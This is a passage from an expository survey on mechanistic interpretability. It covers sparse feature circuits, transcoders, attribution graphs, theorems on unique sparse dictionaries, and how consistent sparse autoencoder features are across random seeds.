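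However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" in this comparison for any coordinate of an activation, not just for entries in an MLP's hidden layer. This included coordinates of MLP outputs, whose axes have no special standing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B with hidden-layer neurons. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results in both ablation tests, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. So small size alone is not a reason to prefer feature circuits to neuron circuits.

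Features are still easier to interpret, as Marks and colleagues showed with a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then found a circuit of 67 features, read examples of text that activated each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to identifying the profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while the classifier's match with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

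The method leaves some of the computation unexplained. The error terms have no interpretation, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A circuit small enough to label by hand may also omit much of the computation. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The method also leaves several choices to the researcher, including the metric, the prompts and the thresholds. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, had to make more of these choices when they applied the method to a larger model, Gemma-1 2B. Their prompts gave examples of a task, such as finding opposites, for the model to continue. The original procedure did not work well, so they grouped tokens by their role in the prompt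 and scored the model on nearly all the examples instead of only the last. The resulting circuit had features that detect which task the examples show and features that carry it out. Other reasonable groupings or metrics could have produced a different circuit, even with the same dictionary.

### Replacing MLP blocks with transcoders

SAE features are harder to connect when an MLP block lies between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames before the block and another feature after it. Patching on one prompt might show that the first feature activates the second, but not whether it always does, or whether a feature for English surnames does the same on other prompts. Each SAE feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron applies a non-linear function, so the effect of one feature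 on the other changes with the input.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole block. It takes the block's input $x$ and calculates

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

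The formula resembles an SAE's, but the target is the block's output instead of the activation that went in. Each feature has an encoder vector $u_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output. Because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the blocks, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same token is

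$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot u_j).$$

Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If $d_i \cdot u_j$ is 0.4, feature $i$ contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.4 when its activation is 1. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat the step for each of those. They handle contributions from other tokens with a similar formula that includes the attention heads.

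They tested the method by trying to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without seeing any text that activates it. The features that contributed most to its activation were for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations. They then checked the text that activates it and found that the guess was right. They also rated transcoder and SAE features blind, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

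In another case, Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the performance that depends on one important MLP block, and it took many more neurons to do the same. Even the full transcoder did not match the original block, and they warn that this approximation error may lose key information. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can trace what a head moves between tokens but not why the head attends to those tokens.

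### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers extended this method to larger models in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), using cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a varied set of prompts.

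Since that match is far from complete, they build a corrected version of the model for each prompt they want to study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, so the outputs match the original exactly. They also freeze two other quantities at the values they had in the original run:

- Attention patterns are the weights that a head gives to earlier tokens. The head uses them to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors.
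- Normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides each vector, to control its size, before a block uses it.

Both normally depend on the activations in a non-linear way. Once they are fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain between one feature and the next. A source feature $s$ therefore contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every path from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream that does not pass through another feature. All the contributions to $t$ add up exactly to its input, and $t$ becomes active if that input is above its threshold.

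This makes the score for a direct connection, $A_{s \to t}$, unambiguous, because in a linear system gradient times activation, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and the effect of setting the source to zero are all equal. This holds only when the prompt, the transcoder features and the choice of what to freeze are fixed.

The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, errors and possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They estimate each node's influence on the output along all paths and keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They then group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG",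 the simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying that word's first letter, to features for saying "DAG".

They test such explanations by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs reflect something in the model, but the tests also froze the attention patterns. When they disturbed the corrected version and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged increasingly in the layers after that.

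The graphs have several gaps:

- They do not explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show how an induction head found the name.
- They do not explain the errors. On one disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had made the model refuse.
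- They omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about a familiar name. To explain why it answers, one has to explain why the first set is inactive.

The imitation may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. For the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", two sparse imitations of the same network gave different graphs. Ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features for Copenhagen in successive layers, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter version is easier to read but hides a process in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

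### Why features might give a more stable answer

These researchers recommend features mainly because people can interpret them. The expectation that feature circuits would also be more stable needs a further argument, based on superposition. If a neuron's activation is a sum of contributions from several variables, its score for a behaviour will depend partly on variables unrelated to that behaviour. These variables change from prompt to prompt, so the scores will change too, and a different set of neurons may pass the threshold. Attention heads have a similar problem because one head can have many unrelated roles. A feature that tracked a single variable would avoid this problem.

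For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with feature A pointing along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and feature B along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the output equals the layer's activation along A's direction, it depends only on A, and its gradient with respect to each neuron is about 0.71.

On the first prompt, A has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and B is inactive. The two neurons have the values (1, 1), and multiplying by the gradient gives each a score of 0.71. On the second prompt, A is unchanged but B also has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the neurons have the values (2, 0). The output is the same because B does not affect it, but the scores change to 1.41 and 0.

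| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| A and B active | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient along its direction. A scores $\sqrt{2} \times 1 \approx 1.41$ on both prompts. B scores $\sqrt{2} \times 0 = 0$ because its direction is at right angles to the gradient. If a circuit includes every unit that scores at least 1, the neuron circuit is empty on the first prompt and contains neuron 1 on the second, while the feature circuit contains A on both.

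The neuron scores are correct, since setting neuron 1 to zero on the second prompt would lower the output by 1.41. On each row, the neuron scores and the feature scores both add up to 1.41, so the choice of axes only affects how that total is divided.

Two researchers can choose different axes for the residual stream and so divide the same total differently, and neither choice is better justified. Hidden neurons are less arbitrary, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why their neuron circuits were so small. But a hidden neuron can still mix several variables, as the example shows.

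Sparsity offers a way to choose the axes. Suppose an activation has length 1 and lies exactly along one feature. With that feature as an axis, the code has a single entry of 1. If one turns the axes by an angle $\theta$, the code has two entries whose absolute values add up to

$$|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|.$$

The sum of the absolute values of the entries is 1 when $\theta$ is zero and rises to 1.41 at 45 degrees. The reconstruction is perfect at every angle, and the squared entries always sum to 1. Only a penalty that favours sparse codes, such as the sum of absolute values, distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones.

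Suppose that in the example A and B are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently and always at $\sqrt{2}$. Exactly one is active on 18 per cent of inputs, and both are active on 1 per cent. With A and B as the dictionary, the average penalty is 0.18 × 1.41 + 0.01 × 2.83, or about 0.28. With the neuron axes, it is 0.19 × 2, or 0.38. (An SAE would need three directions for this, because its activations can't be negative.) Training should therefore favour A and B, whichever axes the researcher started with. If this worked for all the variables in a real network, everyone would arrive at the same features, and the scores would not depend on irrelevant ones.

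But the calculation depends on A and B usually being active separately. If they were always active together, the layer's activation would always be (2, 0). The penalty would then be 2 for the neuron axes, compared with 2.83 for A and B, so training would favour the neuron axes.

Even when A and B are rarely active together, a larger dictionary can cause the same problem. Suppose it has a third feature, C, that points along neuron 1. On the second prompt, the loss is lower when C alone rebuilds (2, 0), with an activation of 2. C then scores 2 × 0.71, or about 1.41, and A scores 0. The feature circuit would contain A on the first prompt and C on the second, though the output depends on A in the same way on both.

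Feature attribution gave the stable answer in the table only because the example assumed the right dictionary. The scoring formulas work equally well with any dictionary, so we cannot use them to tell whether an SAE has learned A and B or something else.

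## Does theory guarantee a unique feature dictionary?

Feature attribution can give a unique answer only if sparsity determines the dictionary. Mathematicians studied sparse dictionaries long before anyone applied them to language models, and proved that sparsity can be enough under certain conditions. Some of their results concern whether an activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and others concern whether the activations determine the dictionary itself.

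### When a given dictionary allows only one code

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, looked for the sparsest way to write a signal as a combination of a dictionary's columns. Whether a sparse combination is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight.

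Call a code $k$-sparse if it has at most $k$ active entries. If $k$ is less than half the spark, no two $k$-sparse codes can produce the same activation. Suppose that $z$ and $z'$ both did. Then

$$D(z - z') = Dz - Dz' = 0.$$

The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so it gives a weighted sum of at most $2k$ columns that equals zero. The spark is greater than $2k$, so those columns are linearly independent. All the weights must therefore be zero, and $z = z'$.

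In $d$ dimensions, any $d + 1$ vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most $d + 1$. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the guarantee could cover up to 384 active features. SAEs typically use far fewer than that, and a dictionary of random directions would almost certainly have the maximum spark. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and others (2025) that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. If two columns were exactly opposite, they would add up to zero, so the spark would be 2 and the guarantee would cover no useful code. SAE activations usually can't be negative, which removes some of this ambiguity, but the spark argument doesn't take that into account.

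The earlier dictionary of three directions in the plane shows what happens without the guarantee. Let

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1), \qquad c = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}.$$

Any two of these are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3, and only codes with a single active entry are certain to be unique. The activation (2, 1) needs two entries, and there are two ways to build it without negative activations:

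$$(2, 1) = 2a + b = a + \sqrt{2}\,c.$$

Both codes are exact and have two active entries. Using the same dictionary, one researcher could report that features $a$ and $b$ are active, and another that $a$ and $c$ are. If $b$ and $c$ have different labels, their written explanations will also differ.

There is no obvious way to choose between the two codes. An SAE that keeps the $k$ largest entries has nothing in its loss to favour either one. A penalty on the sum of the activations favours $a$ and $c$, because 2.41 is less than 3. But researchers mostly use that penalty because the number of active entries is hard to optimise directly, which is no reason to think the code with the smaller sum is closer to what the network does. Accepting whatever the SAE's encoder outputs doesn't settle the choice either, because a second encoder, trained for the same dictionary from a different random seed,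 might output the other code, and nothing makes the first encoder more correct.

A better-motivated rule is to prefer the code with the shortest description, given how each feature usually behaves. Suppose that, when active, $a$ is usually about 2, $b$ about 1 and $c$ about 10. An activation of 1.41 for $c$ would then be unusual, so recording it would take more bits. This rule could favour $a$ and $b$, reversing the penalty's choice. It would settle many ties, but the answer depends on the data used to estimate what is usual, and ordinary SAE training does not minimise description length.

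### When the data determine the dictionary

Now suppose the dictionary is unknown. The activations come from a dictionary $A$ with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them active at a time. Another dictionary $B$, also with $m$ entries, reconstructs every activation exactly with at most $k$ active entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when $B$ must match $A$ up to the order and scale of its entries.

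When $k = 1$, every activation is a multiple of one column of $A$, so the data lie on $m$ lines through the origin. $B$ must have a column along each line and has only $m$ columns, so it must match $A$.

With $k = 2$, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of columns of $A$. If enough activations lie on one plane, at least two of them must use the same pair of columns from $B$, so that pair spans the same plane. The plane spanned by the first and second columns of $A$ intersects the plane spanned by the first and third along the first column. Because $B$ must produce the same planes, it must also have a column along that line.

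The argument works only if the features occur in varied combinations. If two features were always active together, the data would determine only the plane they span, and two other directions in that plane could reconstruct the data just as well.

In general, Hillar and Sommer proved that the dictionary is unique if different $k$-sparse codes always give different activations under $A$, and if the samples are varied enough. It suffices to have

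$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen samples, where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ features out of $m$. If the activation values are random, $k + 1$ samples of every combination are enough. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had needed the same number, but, as Hillar and Sommer recount, they also put conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes.

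For 16 features with three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples would be enough, four for each combination. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Covering every combination 41 times would take about $10^{98}$ samples, and they used 512 million. More text would not fix this, since many combinations of concepts may never occur. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller dataset might still determine the dictionary, though this theorem doesn't guarantee that.

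Language-model activations are not known to meet the other conditions either. SAEs do not reconstruct them exactly, and no one knows how many features a model has or how many are active at once. The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size, so it would not rule out a larger or smaller one that fits the data equally well. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) covers noisy signals, which are closer to practice.

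*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) needs far fewer samples because it seeks a weaker guarantee. It minimises the sum of the absolute values in the codes while keeping reconstruction exact, and asks only that the true dictionary be a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it would lower the sum. The paper assumes that each feature is active independently with some fixed probability and that its value, when active, follows a normal distribution, so some samples can have many active features. If the feature directions are not too similar, the number of samples only has to grow like $K \log K$, where $K$ is the number of features. For 768 features, that is about 5,100 multiplied by a constant.

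Their sample count applies only to a basis, which has as many directions as dimensions, while SAEs use many more directions. Schnass later obtained local results for larger dictionaries in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, assuming evenly spread directions (a tight frame) and activations from a random symmetric distribution. The usual SAE does not fit that model because it allows only positive activations.

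A guarantee that the true dictionary is a local minimum is also much weaker than a guarantee that it is the unique answer. Training that starts close enough to the true dictionary will stay there, but training from a random start may end up in a different minimum. In simulations with two features in two dimensions, Gribonval and Schnass usually found no other minima except reordered or sign-flipped versions of the true dictionary, but they did not prove that this holds in general.

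### When the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one

Sparsity can also select the wrong dictionary. Representing the activation (1, 1) with the composite $c$ gives a lower penalty than representing it with $a$ and $b$, even if the network treats $a$ and $b$ as separate features. A dictionary with room for $c$ therefore has a lower penalty whenever $a$ and $b$ occur together at equal strength.

Using a composite reduces the sparsity penalty most when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose $a$ stands for text in base64 (a way of writing data as characters) and $b$ for letters within such text. A digit in base64 activates only $a$, giving a penalty of 1. A letter activates both $a$ and $b$, giving a penalty of 2, or activates the composite $c$ alone, giving 1.41. The dictionary $\{a, c\}$ therefore has a lower penalty than $\{a, b\}$ for any mix of digits and letters. But in $\{a, c\}$,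 $a$ is inactive on base64 letters, so it no longer stands for base64 in general.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that every locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming that the data come from sparse features at all. For a dictionary with two features that are each sometimes inactive, the condition is easy to state. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\mu$ the average activation of feature 2 over all inputs. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values of

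$$\frac{z_2 - \mu}{\mu}$$

on the inputs where feature 1 is inactive.

In the base64 example, let feature 1 be base64 and feature 2 be letters in base64. Feature 2 is inactive whenever feature 1 is, so the expression can only be −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the pair can be optimal only if both features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a feature that is active only when another one is.

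Independent sparse features easily meet this condition. If feature 2 is active on 1 per cent of inputs, always with the same value, its average is a hundredth of that value. The expression then ranges from −1 to 99 even when feature 1 is inactive, so every angle is allowed. Sparse coding can therefore preserve independent features, but it has to reorganise a hierarchy, even if the network represents the hierarchy directly.

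When Dorrell tested real SAEs, they satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed on data less similar to it. This is one of the few cases where language-model SAEs are known to meet a theorem's conditions. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so two quite different dictionaries could both satisfy them. The failures on other data also suggest that the features partly reflect the researchers' choice of training text.

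Dorrell also found that the optimisation problem becomes convex if the dictionary is wide enough, so every local minimum is a global one. For $N$ activations, a width of $N(N+1)/2$ suffices, which is 500,500 features for 1,000 activations. In this limit, each direction in the data gets its own feature, so the dictionary amounts to a list of the data.

### Theorems about recovering features

Dorrell describes two other recent papers that do assume activations come from sparse features, and prove that an SAE can recover them. Cui and others (2026) proved recovery for extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products with one another. This is a severe restriction, because a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $2d$ such directions. With 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536, well below the 4,096 features in the dictionaries that Nelson and colleagues trained. Tang and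 others (2025) studied an approximation to the SAE loss that is accurate when the features are sparse enough, and showed that only the true features minimise it. No one has established that the features of a language model are sparse enough for either result.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved a result about training, which is more useful in practice than one about the best possible dictionary. They model each activation as a random mixture of a few features with non-negative weights, and there may be many more features than dimensions. For example, a language model that reads about a muddy footprint and a broken window might combine a feature for each to predict the word "burglary".

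Their algorithm makes an SAE sparse by adjusting each feature's bias during training, rather than by penalising activations. The bias is a constant that the encoder adds before computing whether the feature is active. The algorithm sets it so that the feature is active rarely, but still sometimes. They proved that this recovers all the true features under certain conditions on the data.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the data is right. Non-negative weights and sparsity are plausible for language models, and SAEs already assume both, but no one has shown that real activations are random mixtures of this kind. Chen, Sheen and colleagues trained a variant of their algorithm on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and report more consistent features than with benchmark methods. This supports the algorithm but can't confirm that it finds the true features, because no one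 knows what those are.

Nelson and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether two trained SAEs must agree with each other. They first proved that sharing a dictionary does not guarantee agreement. For some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that rebuilds the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. In the plane example, one encoder could use $a$ and $b$ for activations near (2, 1) while another uses $a$ and $c$.

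They then proved that the dictionaries and codes must nearly agree if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error on almost every activation.
- The directions that are active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly independent.
- The active features occur in varied combinations. For example, for every feature there must be pairs of inputs that have that feature in common and no other.
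- The activation values vary enough within each combination.

The condition on directions does the same work as the spark, but only for combinations that the SAE actually uses. For any code $z$ made of such features, it requires

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

If $\delta$ is less than 1, no non-zero code of this kind can produce the zero vector, so two different codes from the data cannot produce the same activation. If $\delta$ is small, two very different codes also cannot produce *nearly* the same activation, which matters when the reconstruction has errors.

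Researchers can partly check these conditions because they apply to a trained SAE. On Pythia-160M activations scaled to length 1, an ordinary SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166. The theorem guarantees exact agreement only as the error goes to zero, so it is not clear that 0.166 is small enough. For the directions, Nelson and colleagues averaged the squared departures from perfect independence and obtained 0.183, whereas random directions would give about 0.10. The theorem depends on the largest departure, which could be much larger than this average suggests. Nelson and colleagues do not show that the conditions on combinations and values hold for Pythia.

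Hierarchical features also violate the condition on combinations. If "letters in base64" is active only alongside "base64", any two inputs that share the narrow feature also share the broad one. A dictionary that replaces the hierarchy with composite features may satisfy the condition. Two SAEs that learn such a dictionary could then agree almost perfectly, even though their features differ from the variables in the network.

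### What a simple encoder cannot do

Most uniqueness results assume that someone can find the best code for each activation. An ordinary SAE's encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and then applies a simple step that sets most entries to zero, without searching for the best code. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even if the dictionary is correct and each code is unique.

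When there are more features than dimensions, some features must interfere with each other in the encoder. Leaving out the bias, suppose the true code is $s$, so the activation is $Ds$ and the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}Ds$. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, the entry for $i$ is correct for every value of $j$ only if $j$ adds nothing to it. If every pair of features can occur together, this must hold for every pair, so $W_{\text{enc}}D$ must be the identity matrix. That is impossible when $m > d$, because the identity matrix has rank $m$, the number of features, while $W_{\text{enc}}D$ passes through only $d$ dimensions and so has rank at most $d$.

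The interference need not be large. If 40 features of similar strength are active, their directions are random in 768 dimensions, and the encoder measures the activation along each feature's direction, then the other 39 features would typically shift each measurement by about $\sqrt{39/768}$, or 0.23 times a feature's activation. Language-model SAEs meet the basic condition of O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, because their dictionaries have more features than dimensions, but they stress that the theorem concerns the worst case. Earlier work proved that a simple encoder can identify the right features with high probability if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. Experiments are needed to find out how badly SAE encoders do on typical text.

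O'Neill and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, one that searched for each code separately matched the true codes over 10 per cent better than the SAE did, and the true dictionary about 10 per cent better. The SAE's weak encoder had therefore affected which directions it learned.

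On GPT-2 small, an encoder with an extra hidden layer gave a slightly lower reconstruction error than a simple encoder (0.055 instead of 0.061) with fewer active features (31 instead of 36 on average). So a different SAE could find better codes than the simple encoder did. But the two SAEs had also learned different dictionaries, so the result does not isolate the effect of the encoder. A more powerful encoder does not guarantee the best code either. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap between the encoder's code and the best one disappears only if the encoder is both flexible enough and trained well enough.

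The gap also weakens an attempt to apply the classical theory directly to SAEs. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that SAEs that keep exactly $k$ entries should learn the same dictionary from every seed. Their argument requires perfect reconstruction, sufficiently varied data, and what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. They proved that this property implies the spark condition.

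But a one-layer encoder can't have the round-trip property for every code when there are more features than dimensions. The interference argument applies here too, because keeping the $k$ largest entries does not correct their values. Training therefore does not ensure the spark condition in the way Song and colleagues suggest, but the dictionary may still satisfy it, since the round-trip property is only one way to prove that it does.

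Their experiment shows that an SAE can approximately recover the true features. They also used 16 features in eight dimensions with three active at a time, and they gave the SAE the correct number of features and the correct $k$. The 50,000 samples included about 89 for each combination of three features, far more than the four that Hillar and Sommer require. The SAE that kept exactly three entries learned directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard SAE trained on the same data reached only 0.63. The data were varied enough to determine the dictionary, so uniqueness in theory did not ensure that training would find it. The agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds on real activations has to be measured.

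### Features that do not add up

All the recovery theorems assume that an activation is the sum of the network's features, each multiplied by its strength. This assumption does not follow from the more familiar one that the network stores each feature along a direction and reads it off along that same direction. The following example satisfies the familiar assumption, but no dictionary can represent all its features correctly.

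Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is then a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction to determine whether something, such as an animal or a house, is large. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as variables.

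A dictionary of animals can reconstruct these activations, and so can a dictionary of attributes. A dictionary with both cannot give every feature its proper strength, because the animals and the attributes would each add up to the whole activation, and together they would produce twice that. Halving all the strengths would fix the reconstruction, but then no feature would have the value that the circuits read.

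The sparsity penalty would favor the animal dictionary. If an elephant is an equal mixture of all 50 attributes, with total length 1, each attribute has a strength of about 0.14. These strengths add up to a penalty of about 7, compared with 1 for a single elephant feature. Training might find the animal dictionary every time, and circuits that look up facts about elephants would be easy to read. However, a circuit that uses size would appear to depend on up to 1,000 animals. The attribute dictionary would make the size circuit simple but give the elephant circuit 50 inputs.

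One objection is that only the attributes are real features here, because the model can't represent an elephant apart from them. A model that needed to represent a small, pink elephant would benefit from a separate "elephant" direction. But even without that direction, a circuit that responds to the elephant's combination of attributes would still be part of the model, and it would be hard to recognise if it were described through 50 attributes.

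The example is hypothetical, and no one has established how common such arrangements are in language models. If they are common, different circuits in the same layer may need different dictionaries, and a theorem that guarantees a unique sparse dictionary would identify the wrong one for some of those circuits. One could instead start from the weights, separate the network into simple circuits, and define each circuit's features as the directions it reads and writes.

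## Do SAEs trained with different random seeds find the same features?

Researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, change only the random seed that sets the initial weights, and compare the features they learn. The reported share of features that match ranges from 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. Some of that variation comes from how researchers count a match, and some from real differences between the SAEs.

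### Matching features between runs

The order of the features is arbitrary, so a comparison must first pair them up. The usual measure of how closely two features match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

The simplest method pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but several features can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. The simple method pairs both with B1, for an average of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.8, because the other one-to-one pairing averages 0.5.

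In practice this choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978.

The share of features that two SAEs appear to have in common depends on how similar two features must be to count as a match. Many studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the best of 16,384 random candidates would reach only about 0.15, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the share of features that reappeared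 reliably fell for every type of SAE they tested.

Some researchers report an average similarity instead of a count of shared features, but almost the same average can go with very different counts. If half the features match at 0.95 and half at 0.45, the average is 0.70 and half the features count as shared under the 0.7 cut-off. If every feature matches at 0.69, none do. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, a count based on the 0.7 cut-off, and a stricter count that also compares the encoders.

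### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a strict criterion to count shared features in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

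By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on a block in the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent, although their training used the same text in the same order. The similarity scores formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs, so the low figures don't come mainly from pairs that fell just short of the standard.

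Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the remaining features, but not all. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results better than one that fell to zero.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another model could predict quite accurately from that description where it was active. The Hungarian algorithm had paired it with a feature for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee that another run would find the feature.

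In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per activation, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which penalise the sum of the feature activations, than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest, even at the same sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the low overlap between seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima. Low overlap alone doesn't show a Rashomon problem, which also requires the dictionaries to be equally good.

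High overlap can also be misleading if the SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which they think helps explain why other researchers had matched features so successfully between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

### Higher agreement with other settings

Song and colleagues argue that this view is too pessimistic and that the right architecture and training can produce consistent features. They measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $m$ features each, it is

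$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert},$$
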